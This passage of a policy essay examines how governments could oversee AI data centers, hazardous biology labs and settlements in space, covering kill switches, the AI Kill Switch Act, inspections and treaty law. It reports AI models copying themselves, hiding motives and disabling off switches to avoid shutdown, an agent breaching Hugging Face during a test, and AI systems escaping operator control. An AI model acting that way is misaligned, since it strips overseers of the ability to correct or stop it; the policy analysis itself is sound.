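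These precautions would also keep inspectors out. An inspector in a data center on the ground can count the chips, look for unauthorized connections and copy the logs. In orbit, officials would depend on information the operator sent them. They might tell from a satellite's heat that its chips were running, but not what they were computing. An inspection before launch could check only the hardware.

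Governments have good reason to want powerful models protected from theft, so they may be reluctant to forbid this design. They could instead require a separate monitoring chip that reports on the computing without revealing the model's weights. Inspectors would have to examine the chip before launch, because they could not do so afterward.

### A shutdown system built in before launch

Leicht concludes that companies should not be allowed to launch large amounts of computing without an "ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" that governments control. The system has to be installed before launch because nobody can add hardware to a satellite in orbit. Without it, Leicht fears that a government could do too little about a dangerous AI system in orbit, or overreact to a minor one by blowing up valuable infrastructure.

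In the simplest version of a remote shutdown, an official sends a coded command and the chips stop. This would work against a defiant firm unless the firm could block the signal or alter the receiver. It would be less reliable against an AI system that had taken over the satellite's communications.

Leicht suggests a dead man's switch that would shut down the chips unless they kept receiving permission from the ground, perhaps as a digitally signed message every few days. A government could then stop a constellation's computing by cutting off its communications, so control over ground stations would give it much more leverage. Galaxy 15 recovered in a slightly similar way by accident, when a loss of power finally forced its computer to restart.

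A long interval between messages could let a rogue system keep working for days after officials cut it off, but with a short one, a solar storm or a failed antenna might shut down satellites that hospitals or banks were using. The switch would have to be in hardware that the AI could not reprogram. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling their off switches to avoid being turned off. A switch on a satellite would not stop copies of the AI that had already left the satellite.

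Leicht wants developers to build these controls from hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that let outsiders check or restrict a chip's use. Researchers are also interested in these mechanisms as a way to verify a future AI treaty between the United States and China. There is little time to include them in the first large constellations, because Nvidia and SpaceX have already designed Starmind's computing hardware together (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). If the first satellites launch in 2027 without a shutdown system, they could still be running well into the 2030s.

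### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a shutdown requirement, though it was not designed for satellites. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* argues that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

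The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department could order a company to act after a serious incident, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or an AI system interfering with its own shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

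These duties do not depend on where the chips are, so they would apply to a covered model on Starmind. They would be most useful if the firm cooperated, because it would already have had to prepare a working shutdown method. But the bill would not give the government its own way to shut the model down. Leicht objects that such a law is not enough if officials cannot reach the systems it covers.

A company that refused to comply would face fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That would ruin most companies, but one that expected to have superintelligence within weeks might accept the fines. The department would also have to verify compliance, for example through audits, transmitted data or on-site inspection. Inspectors cannot visit a satellite, and the company would control most of the other evidence.

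The bill also has a gap that applies on the ground as well as in orbit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. One of Leicht's two emergencies, a company secretly using a new model to build superintelligence, could fall outside the bill for the same reason.

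In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then.

### Who would control the switch

A government-controlled shutdown system would close some of these gaps but give officials great power. If much of the world's computing moved to orbit, whoever controlled the system could threaten a company over a political dispute or cut off a foreign country's hospitals and banks. Leicht calls detailed remote oversight "tremendously power-concentrating" and does not want governments to improvise it in a crisis and hand it to an unconstrained president. As a warning, Leicht cites the Pentagon's use of its supply-chain authority in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

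A shutdown requirement would give foreign customers particular reason to worry, because a government as well as the company could then interrupt their service. Bernstein (2026), in *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine*, reports that a disruption this fall left Ukrainian forces without Starlink. Security chiefs in the space industry responded by calling for clearer terms of service and for countries to have sovereign control of the systems they rely on.

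The switch would also attract attackers. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through a single weakness in the company's ground systems. Someone who stole the codes for an orbital shutdown system might turn off an entire constellation. An attacker could trigger a dead man's switch without the codes by blocking the permission messages for long enough. Blocking them would be difficult if many stations could send them, since the messages would be short and satellites could relay them by laser.

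Governments could reduce these risks by requiring several officials, perhaps including a judge, to approve a shutdown, and by giving each satellite its own codes. Both measures would slow a response. The delay might be acceptable if a firm was breaking an export rule but dangerous if an AI system was escaping its operator's control. A sensible system would have a quick procedure for pausing the chips for a few hours and a slower one for keeping them off.

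### Anti-satellite weapons as a backstop

An American shutdown requirement would not cover a Chinese constellation, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to give Washington the shutdown codes. Leicht therefore cautiously defends anti-satellite weapons, mainly as a deterrent between countries. A state that recklessly tried to build superintelligence in orbit could threaten everyone else's security, but it might not try if other states could destroy its satellites.

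Leicht argues that satellites are well suited to this kind of deterrence because their owners cannot hide them or put them in bunkers. However, one country could launch satellites faster than its rivals built weapons, and then dominate space. Rivals might also be afraid to shoot, since debris could keep them from launching their own satellites. Leicht answers that the debris would hurt the dominant country most, because it would have the most to lose, so even countries without large space programs could deter a superpower with what Leicht calls "mutually-assured Kessler syndrome". Leicht would keep these weapons on the ground, and acknowledges that they are imprecise and could escalate a conflict. Building many of them might also make satellites so expensive to insure that nobody would put data centers in orbit.

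The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. Another Lowy Institute article warns that a government could interpret an attack on an orbital data center as part of a wider campaign against its satellites. Militaries use satellites to communicate and to watch for attacks, so the government might feel it had to respond before losing more. It could also mistake a malfunction or debris for an attack. The article recommends that governments, cloud companies and satellite operators set up crisis channels, and that governments settle the wartime legal status of these satellites before companies deploy them. Those measures would help with accidents but would not make a deliberate attack much safer.

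Debris is also more useful as a threat than as a way to stop computing. A chain of collisions could take years or decades to spread through an orbit, and many satellites would keep working in the meantime. The threat depends on an opponent that fears losing its satellites, as governments and commercial firms usually do. A firm that expected to need its satellites for only a few more weeks might not be deterred, and nobody knows whether an AI system that had stopped obeying its operator would be.

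## Hazardous biology in orbit

A laboratory in orbit would be as hard for officials to reach as an orbital data center. Distance can also protect people when the hazard is a microbe, because a leak hundreds of kilometers up infects nobody on the ground. Some scientists have therefore proposed that governments do certain dangerous biology off Earth. But a private firm might want the same distance to escape biosafety rules, which govern how laboratories contain organisms that cause disease.

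### A quarantine station for soil from Mars

In the summer of 1978, 16 professors spent ten weeks at NASA's Ames Research Center designing an orbiting laboratory for Martian soil. NASA was then considering a mission to bring some back to Earth. The Viking landers had found no clear sign of life on Mars, but they had examined only a tiny part of the planet. According to *Safeguarding Earth from Martians* (2017), a history of the study, the professors wanted scientists to treat the soil as hazardous until tests showed it was safe.

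One option was to sterilize the soil on its way to Earth, but that would probably have ruined much of the soil's scientific value. The others were a high-security laboratory on the ground and one in orbit. The professors concentrated on orbit because nobody had studied it in detail. They named the project Antaeus, after a giant in Greek myth who drew his strength from the ground until Hercules held him in the air. A Martian microbe might similarly thrive once it touched Earth's biosphere.

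NASA's *Orbiting Quarantine Facility* (1981) describes three barriers between the soil and the public. The first is a set of sealed cabinets in which scientists would handle the soil with mechanical arms. The second is the laboratory module containing the cabinets, which would have its own air supply and a decontamination area at the entrance. The third is the space surrounding the facility.

A crew of five would receive one kilogram of Martian material, store 900 grams and spend 60 days testing the rest. They would mix some of it with living cells from more than 100 Earth species to see whether it harmed the cells. If they found life, they could continue the tests for up to six and a half years. If the laboratory module became contaminated, a rocket kit could raise it from the station's orbit at 296 kilometers to one at 8,000 kilometers, where it would stay for a very long time.

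Using NASA's very optimistic estimates for the Space Shuttle, the professors put the cost at $1.66 billion if the soil proved lifeless and $2.2 billion if it did not. Even the lower figure is $16.6 million per gram tested. NASA never built the station.

The idea returned in June 2026, with the Moon in place of Earth orbit. In *Protecting earth from extraterrestrial contamination*, Moxley and Ricciardi (2026) propose a quarantine laboratory on the Moon for all samples from other worlds. Moxley runs a security consultancy in Idaho, and Ricciardi studies invasive species at McGill University. They reason that an alien microbe could spread like an invasive species, with effects that nobody could predict or reverse. According to McGill University's *NASA should build a biocontainment facility on the moon to protect Earth* (2026), robots would handle the samples, and the two researchers think no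 existing laboratory on Earth can guarantee containment.

Ricciardi also worries about microbes that come from Earth. In an interview for *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples* (David, 2026), he describes "rebound contamination", in which a spacecraft carries a microbe to Mars, the microbe evolves there, and a later mission brings it back. As evidence that microbes change in space, he and Moxley cite bacteria from the International Space Station that now differ genetically from their relatives on Earth.

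### Why distance may not be enough

Moomaw's *Orbital Capture and Containment* (2001) identifies cost as the main objection to orbital quarantine, but there are others. A small orbital laboratory could run only superficial tests, covering a tiny fraction of the ways a microbe might damage ecosystems. Laboratories on the ground already hold organisms as dangerous as the Ebola virus and have room for far more equipment. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) recommended designing a Mars quarantine facility to biosafety level 4, the highest level of laboratory security.

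A contaminated station must also never fall, because reentry would not reliably sterilize the wreckage. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, searchers recovered an experiment with live worms still inside. At 296 kilometers, air drag would bring a station down unless someone kept boosting it indefinitely. Antaeus proposed moving the station to the 8,000-kilometer orbit, but a Shuttle would first have had to deliver the rocket kit.

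Even an intact station has regular traffic with the ground. In the longer Antaeus scenario, Shuttles would have delivered about 80 supply modules and taken the used ones home with the station's waste, and crews would have gone home too. Each return trip would have given an organism a chance to get past the barriers. Containment on Earth would still have been needed after the station's tests. According to *Quarantine and protocol*, a chapter of the Antaeus report, samples that seemed lifeless would then have gone to a containment laboratory on the ground.

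Moomaw thinks the most dangerous moment is the landing of the sample capsule, which could partly burn up, break open or lose its parachute. An orbital laboratory would prevent such an accident only for samples it found dangerous, since the others would still have to land. As a cheaper precaution, Moomaw suggests leaving the capsule in orbit until a Shuttle could collect it in an armored container.

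The lunar proposal avoids the risk of a falling station, but people living near the laboratory could still carry organisms back to Earth when they go home. NASA defines its duty to prevent contamination as covering the whole "Earth–Moon system", according to *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration*. A laboratory on the Moon would therefore need its own strict containment and could not rely on its isolation instead.

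These arguments for isolation are strongest for material that starts out in space. Examining Martian soil before it lands could prevent a disaster, but a pathogen from Earth would first have to be launched, and a failed launch could release it. Governments that want distance from a known disease can study it more cheaply on an island, as the United States long did with foot-and-mouth disease on Plum Island, off Long Island. Containment is therefore a weak reason for a firm to take ordinary pathogens to orbit.

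### Biological review on the International Space Station

A firm sending an experiment to the International Space Station today would face stricter rules than on the ground. According to a NASA guide for researchers, the station accepts only organisms of biosafety levels 1 and 2, which range from harmless microbes to ones that cause moderately serious disease. Level 1 organisms usually need one sealed layer, while level 2 organisms need two, or three if they infect people easily or spread through the air. Many universities have laboratories for level 3 organisms, which the station does not allow. NASA's *JSC Safety and Health Requirements* (2023) also bans level 3 and 4 materials from the grounds of the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where the agency conducts its biosafety reviews.

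A panel that includes microbiologists, physicians and workplace safety specialists assesses every biological payload, according to NASA's *Biosafety Review Board (BRB)*. NASA also encourages companies to send their data to a Russian medical institute if their experiments will use Russian vehicles or the Russian part of the station.

Voyager's *Black Box IDD* (2025), a guide for customers whose experiments the company runs on the station, requires them to submit their biological data seven and a half months before launch. The experiment then goes through three safety reviews. In the last five months, customers can remove materials but cannot add any. After loading the experiment, they must certify exactly what is inside and hand over the hardware in a clear sealed bag, so that inspectors can see any leak.

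Organisms can also change in orbit. In 2006 researchers grew a bacterium that causes food poisoning aboard a Space Shuttle, and it killed mice faster than the same bacterium grown on the ground. A second flight confirmed the result. A review before launch could therefore underestimate how dangerous an organism will be when it returns.

But these rules are conditions for using a station that governments own, not general laws about biology in space. They will end with the station unless someone adopts them elsewhere.

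### Private stations and uncrewed capsules

NASA plans to retire the International Space Station around 2030, and several companies hope to replace it (Stover and Bukley, *Mind the Gap*, 2024). One of them, Voyager, now helps its customers pass NASA's review. If it ran its own station, it would have to decide how to review experiments there.

NASA will probably keep much of its influence at first, because it will be a major customer and can set conditions for any station that houses its astronauts. *The next space station will be private. Its geopolitics will not be* predicts that investors and foreign governments will judge other stations by the same standards. A station with several customers also has good commercial reasons to screen experiments, since one leak could sicken the crew and ruin everyone else's work. Lax rules are most likely on a station that one company owns and uses alone.

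The operator of an uncrewed capsule has even less reason to copy NASA's review, which exists largely to protect the crew. On the ground, weak containment endangers the staff, who may complain or report it, but a capsule has no one aboard to do so.

No American agency has general authority over what a capsule does in orbit, so the FAA would be the main federal reviewer of its experiments. Under eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, the applicant must declare hazardous materials, which include infectious substances. But the regulation does not set biosafety levels or require layers of containment or a review board. An FAA official could ask the government's disease experts about a suspicious experiment, but the regulation does not require this.

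Protections for medical research subjects can easily lapse on private flights that don't involve NASA. The Common Rule, a federal policy, protects NASA's astronauts by letting research subjects refuse an experiment without penalty, but it generally applies only to federally funded research. Dorit Donoviel, a space medicine researcher, told O'Callaghan, a journalist writing in Aerospace America, that without public money "you can pretty much do what you want to humans".

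That overstates the gap, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules protecting people in drug and device trials, whoever funds them. Still, Donoviel and 24 other experts found the gap serious enough to call for new rules in *Ethically cleared to launch* (2023), an article in the journal Science. They note that international agreements do not address commercially sponsored research on people. By O'Callaghan's count, governments led or sponsored only five of the 12 human spaceflights in 2023.

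### Varda's wait for permission to land

Reentry gives officials another chance to intervene. Varda launched its first capsule in June 2023 without a license to bring it back. The capsule made crystals of ritonavir, an HIV drug, and Varda hoped to land the capsule that summer. In September the FAA refused a license and the US Air Force declined to let Varda use its range in Utah. The capsule stayed in orbit with the crystals aboard until Varda satisfied both agencies the following February.

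Officials had doubts about the landing rather than the drug, but they could use the same licensing power against a company that wanted to bring back a dangerous organism, because a license application must describe the hazardous materials aboard and their containers. In April 2024 the FAA announced that it would check for reentry approval before letting companies launch capsules designed to survive reentry, so it can now raise objections while the capsule is still on the ground.

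Varda's next capsule landed in South Australia in February 2025. An American company needs an FAA license wherever it lands a capsule, so Varda was subject to both American and Australian regulators.

Refusing a company permission to land its capsule is less effective once the capsule is in orbit with a dangerous organism aboard. A capsule a few hundred kilometers up will eventually fall anyway, and its heat shield might protect the organism on the way down. Officials might then prefer a controlled landing at a guarded site to an accidental one elsewhere, even if the company had misled them, though they could still punish it afterward.

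Officials also cannot use reentry approval as leverage over an experiment that produces only data, because the spacecraft, like a data center satellite, never has to land intact.

### The tardigrades on Beresheet

The FAA can review only what it knows about. In February 2019 a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida with Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL. The lander carried a miniature library from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that wants to preserve a record of civilization. The group had added thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water, and had not told SpaceIL or the government. Beresheet crashed on the Moon that April, and the public learned about the animals in August.

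The tardigrades were harmless and could not revive without water. Declaring them might not have stopped the mission, since the voluntary international guidelines on contamination required little more than paperwork for a Moon lander. But the same method would have worked for something dangerous. The foundation hid the animals from the lander's owner as well as from regulators, so even an honest owner could not have declared them.

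In March 2024 the FAA began requiring a complete list of the contents of every payload, including any that belong to someone other than the spacecraft's owner. The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) gives the growing number and complexity of payloads as the reason and does not mention Beresheet. The policy would make an omission like the one on Beresheet easier to punish but not much easier to detect, because it does not require anyone to open the payload and compare it with the list. NASA's review for the station also relies heavily on what companies declare, though its inspectors do handle the hardware.

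### Which biological rules reach orbit

The table shows how the main rules would apply to an American firm that paid for its own laboratory in orbit.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it bind the firm in orbit? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons, and organisms held without a peaceful justification | Yes, through national law |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IX | Contamination of space, and harm to Earth from extraterrestrial matter | Only through national law, and it may not cover organisms from Earth |
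| American select agent rules | Possession and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | On the ground before launch, but probably not in orbit |
| American policy on dangerous pathogen research | Mainly research with federal funding | Mostly no |
| FAA payload review | Safety of launch and reentry | Yes, but it sets no biosafety standard |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the law that most clearly applies in orbit. Each member must prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". A satellite on a member's register is under that member's jurisdiction, so the convention applies there too. American law also makes it a crime for Americans to develop such weapons anywhere, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

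However, the convention does not ban dangerous research with a peaceful purpose, such as work on vaccines, and sets no safety standards for it. It also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program on its own territory for well over a decade after joining. A few countries have never joined, including Israel, which would have had jurisdiction over Beresheet.

Article IX requires states to explore space without contaminating it harmfully, and to avoid harming Earth's environment by bringing in "extraterrestrial matter". That term clearly covers Martian soil. *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (Whetsel, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes how NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) have planned for samples from Mars on the principle of "assured containment". But an ordinary pathogen that came back after six months in a capsule would not obviously be extraterrestrial.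 Ricciardi's microbe, which left Earth and evolved on Mars, would be a harder case.

American policy on dangerous pathogen research depends heavily on who pays for it. The strictest rules cover gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind until officials wrote a new policy. A firm that uses its own money is largely outside such controls, whether its laboratory is in the United States or in orbit. To address this gap, the order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and for new legislation if existing powers proved too weak. Such a firm would still have trouble finding university partners, because an institution that breaks the funding rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

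The select agent rules do not depend on funding. Anyone in the United States who wants to possess one of several dozen especially dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. A firm could not avoid these rules by doing its experiments in orbit, because it would first have to hold the organism on the ground. It could start from another country, but it would then be subject to that country's rules and rely on its rockets.

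Orbit would therefore free the firm from few of the rules that bind it on the ground. The main benefit would be that nobody could visit unannounced.

### Cheaper havens on land

Some companies already avoid medical regulation by operating in places much closer than orbit. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses choose the regulations of one of several dozen countries or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has used a clinic there to offer a gene therapy meant to build muscle, for about $25,000. The FDA has not approved the treatment, but Americans can fly to Roatán to receive it.

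The first private visitors to the space station on an Axiom flight paid about $55 million each, or 2,200 times as much. Sending equipment instead is also expensive. In its 2021 price list, NASA charged $20,000 to deliver a kilogram of cargo and $130,000 for an hour of an astronaut's time. An automated laboratory would save on astronaut time, but its owner could not easily fix a blocked tube or try a new method.

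Próspera also shows that a haven on land can lose the support of its host. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional. Próspera's developer filed a claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion under a trade agreement and continued to operate. A satellite would be safer from a hostile host, but so far Próspera's clinics have not needed that protection. Customers who dislike the uncertainty have other choices, such as Montana, which passed a law in 2025 to license clinics that offer drugs after only the first stage of human testing.

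A firm that wanted to handle dangerous microbes without supervision might not need a friendly government if it could work in secret, which is easier in a warehouse than in orbit. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers whose labels named at least 20 infectious agents. Its owner had not asked anyone for permission. An orbital laboratory could not be discovered by chance in this way, but its owner would have to describe it to several agencies before launch.

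Companies will pay to do biology in orbit mainly when they need weightlessness. Varda went there to make better drug crystals, and it needs the FDA's approval to sell medicines in the United States, so a reputation for avoiding regulators would hurt its business. SpaceBorn United, a Dutch company that O'Callaghan describes, wants to grow human embryos in space and eventually enable births there. It chose orbit for the gravity conditions, which no clinic in Honduras can reproduce, but it could also benefit from the lack of clear rules. SpaceBorn is therefore a more realistic test of biological regulation in orbit than a firm with a secret pathogen, although any children would still return to a country that regulates how children are conceived.

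## Settlements on the Moon and Mars

The people who run a data center or an automated laboratory in orbit stay on Earth, where police can find them. In a settlement, workers would live where they work, perhaps for life, and could start making their own rules. So far, the longest stay on the Moon has been about three days, in 1972, and no one has been to Mars. Puumala, Sivula and Lehto (2023) describe SpaceX's plan to send crews to Mars in the 2020s and begin a permanent, self-sufficient settlement.

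### Deudney's case against settlement

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that colonizing space would make human extinction more likely. He wants humanity to give up colonization for "at least several centuries" (quoted in Milligan 2024, *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*). Much of *Dark Skies* is about war, but part of the book concerns technologies that governments might want to restrict, such as AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule).

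A settlement could do the restricted work itself. Fenwick (2022) reports in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* that Deudney thinks people on Earth could not stop other colonies from developing unfriendly AI, because the colonies would be outside their direct influence. A ban would also work only if every settlement complied. Roy (2020) explains in a review of the book, also titled *Dark Skies*, that a single isolated settlement could break an agreement against modifying humans.

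A settlement could also weaken restrictions on Earth without building anything dangerous itself. Deudney calls this "restraint reversal". As Al Globus, an advocate of settlement, describes it in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, military tension with settlements could lead governments to loosen nuclear weapons treaties and limits on other dangerous technologies. A government that suspected a settlement of building a forbidden AI system might want its own.

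Deudney doubts that settlers would have much say over dangerous activities in their colonies. Colonies "are more likely to be micro-totalitarian than free", according to a talk discussed in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016). The main evidence is that ships have never been democracies. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) replies that 18th-century pirate ships were, but pirates did not depend on their captains for air. Zach Weinersmith, coauthor of *A City on Mars*, told 80,000 Hours that early settlements might resemble old company towns, mostly in a bad way. This would make it easier for an owner to hide dangerous work, because an employee who wanted to report it would depend on the owner for air and transport home.

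### Replies from defenders of settlement

Roy's main reply is that the advantages of these technologies are so great that people will develop them on Earth anyway, and that only a totalitarian world government could prevent it. If so, settlements are irrelevant, but all other attempts at restriction are hopeless too. Someone who thinks limits on Earth could work, even partly, still has reason to worry about settlements beyond the reach of those limits. Roy is more convincing about timing, at least for AI, which is advancing much faster than plans for Mars. Fenwick notes that Deudney hardly considers how soon advanced AI might arrive.

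Roy and Globus argue that space could make dangerous research safer, because scientists could work in a remote laboratory that someone could destroy if anything escaped. This plan is reasonable for a microbe, but an AI system could send out a copy of itself before anyone destroyed the laboratory, since a radio signal takes only three to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. The plan also assumes that a responsible government controls the laboratory, while Deudney worries about laboratories outside such control. Globus concedes part of this, writing that a spacefaring civilization could create a dangerous new species much more easily because it could hide the work in one or a few settlements.

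Other critics doubt Deudney's remedy more than the danger. Milligan sees no realistic way to give up space expansion, however great the risk. *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review in Law & Liberty, asks what other countries would do to stop a great power from colonizing Mars. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) instead proposes stronger institutions, first a more powerful United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually a federation of planets. A settlement inside such a federation would be subject to its law. But Crawford acknowledges that even a federal government for Earth faces formidable political obstacles, and a Mars settlement might come first.

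Deudney is probably right that a ban would be hard to enforce across many independent settlements. Whether settlements would be independent depends on law and supplies.

### Whose law applies

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over its facilities and their crews on the Moon or Mars, just as it does in orbit. Article VI also requires a state to authorize and supervise any private settlement there. An American company would therefore still be subject to American law in such a settlement.

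The law becomes less clear as a settlement grows. A dome made from Martian soil was never launched, so it may not be a space object that a state can register. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty mentions objects constructed on a celestial body, but only to protect their ownership. A child born in the dome may not legally count as a member of any crew.

Governments could fill some of these gaps by regulating their citizens wherever they live, as the United States does with biological weapons. But a child born abroad to two American citizens is generally a citizen only if one parent has lived in the United States. Settlers' children would therefore usually be Americans, but their grandchildren might not be, unless Congress changed the rule.

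### Inspecting a settlement

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, opens "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states. The article does not mention stations in orbit, so China could use it to ask to visit an American laboratory on the Moon, but not an American data center in orbit.

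The right has limits. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the hosts can take safety precautions and avoid disruption. Access is also "on a basis of reciprocity", which probably means that a country that refuses visits can be refused them in return, though a government could read it as limiting visits to countries that have their own facilities to open. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is stronger because it gives its members' observers access to every station at any time. Governments have carried out dozens of inspections under it. No staffed station yet exists on another world to inspect under Article XII.

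A surprise inspection on Mars would be impossible. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, the trip takes more than half a year, and the inspectors might have to buy seats from the company they were inspecting. The company's staff would have plenty of time to delete an AI model or sterilize a culture. Inspections on the Moon could be much more useful because it is only about three days away. But Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty does not authorize inspectors to search computers or stop work on the Moon or Mars.

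Governments also could not legally keep troops nearby, because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (FAA copy) forbids military bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers on celestial bodies.

### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XVI, a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty one year after giving written notice. A government could announce its withdrawal after a ship left for Mars and be out of the treaty before the next launch window. No state has left the treaty, although Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement, which has far fewer parties, in January 2024.

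Only states can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty under Article XVI, so a settlement could not. If its home state withdrew, that state would no longer owe the other parties supervision of the settlement under Article VI or access for visits under Article XII. The state's own laws would still bind the settlers until its legislature repealed them. The state would also remain bound by the conventions on liability and registration unless it withdrew from those separately.

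A country that only wanted lax rules would gain little by withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty, since it could stay in and supervise badly. It would have a better reason to leave if it wanted to claim territory on Mars, which Article II prohibits. Many lawyers think customary international law also prohibits such claims, so other countries might reject them. But a successful claim would put the settlement more firmly under a government's control.

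### Starlink's "free planet"

In 2020, people who signed up to test Starlink had to agree that Mars is a "free planet" and that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over ...", as Phaup describes in a law journal's blog. Disputes over service on Mars, or on the way there, would be resolved under "self-governing principles" that settlers would establish later. The 2025 version of the terms, quoted by the blogger disktnk, keeps this language for Mars but applies Texas law to service on Earth and the Moon.

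The clause's claim that Mars is free is fairly sound, but its claim that no country has authority over activities there is not. *Is Mars a “Free Planet,” and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?*, a space lawyer's post on the blog Ground Based Space Matters, accepts that Mars is probably free because Article II stops countries from claiming it. But a country can have authority over people and equipment without owning the ground beneath them. The Moon has the same status under Article II, and SpaceX applied Texas law there.

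Salmeri (2020) argues in SpaceNews that the clause should be void because it conflicts with American obligations under the treaty. Those obligations fall on the United States, not on SpaceX or its customers, so the treaty might not by itself void a private contract. A simpler objection is that two private parties cannot sign away a government's powers. A court might let SpaceX and a customer settle a billing dispute as they agreed, but their agreement cannot stop the FAA from refusing a launch or prosecutors from charging a settler with a crime.

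The clause has no practical effect for now because Starlink has no customers on Mars, but it shows that SpaceX would like settlers to govern themselves, at least in disputes with SpaceX. A settlement that relied on the company for transport and communications might have little bargaining power when the principles were written.

### What a settlement would need from Earth

Estimates of how many people a Mars settlement needs differ widely because researchers mean different things by self-sufficiency. Space.com's *We could start a settlement on Mars with just 22 people* describes a model that assumes fresh supplies about every two years. Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, puts the minimum for a self-sustaining outpost at 110 people, according to International Business Times. He compares the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have available.

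Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modeled a Mars settlement and found that it could reach a self-sufficient population of one million within 100 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*. After the first dozen settlers, ships would carry 100 to 200 people each. Of the five main consumables, energy, water, oxygen and construction material could come from Mars from early on. Food would take much longer, and settlers would import it in the meantime.

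Opportunities to launch to Mars come about 46 times a century, and a government could attach conditions to the cargo each time. The table lists what it could withhold. Only the entry on when food imports would end comes from a published model; the other entries are rough judgments.

| What comes from Earth | How soon a cutoff would hurt | When settlers might stop needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Crew rotation | At the next planned flight home | When most people stay for life |
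| Money | When suppliers stop giving credit | When settlers buy little from Earth or have something to sell |
| Food | Months to years, depending on stores | Within a century, in Cannon and Britt's model |
| Spare parts | Days to years, depending on the part | When local factories can make precision machinery |
| Medicine | Weeks for some patients | Simple drugs fairly early, complex ones much later |
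| Advanced chips | Years, as old ones fail | Probably last |

Spare parts would be a problem from the start. Engineers at MIT studied Mars One, a failed private venture that planned to send settlers on one-way trips. In the 2014 version of their analysis, spare parts made up 62% of the cargo landed after about 11 years. The updated version, *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission*, found that costs would keep growing because each new crew would add more people who needed supplies.

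Chips would probably be the last product a settlement still had to import, because making them requires so many other industries. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. One of these machines can weigh about 180 tonnes, more than Forethought assumes Starship can carry even to Earth orbit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. To match that workforce, Cannon and Britt's city of a million would need about one resident in 12, not counting workers at suppliers. Settlers could make simpler chips much sooner. Advanced robots could shorten all these timelines, since most estimates assume that people do the work.

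### Using supplies as leverage

The supplies that settlers need most, such as food, would be the hardest to withhold. Stopping food shipments could kill children and other people who had nothing to do with the forbidden work, and few democratic governments would carry out a threat to do so. A ban on chip shipments would be more humane and would target AI more directly, but it would take effect slowly. If chips failed no faster on Mars than Forethought assumes they would in orbit, most would still work after five years. Settlers who expected a ban could also stockpile spares.

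Dangerous biological research would be harder to control this way. The equipment for it can fit on a few benches, and a settlement would need much of it for medicine and farming. However, a leak would infect the settlers first.

A government trying to cut off a settlement's supplies would also need the carrier's cooperation. SpaceX owns an AI developer and would probably run the ships, so it might be both the settlement's main supplier and the owner of the forbidden project. The American government could still block launches, but this would work only if no other country offered replacements. China might offer them to gain a foothold in the settlement.

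### An outpost, a town and an independent community

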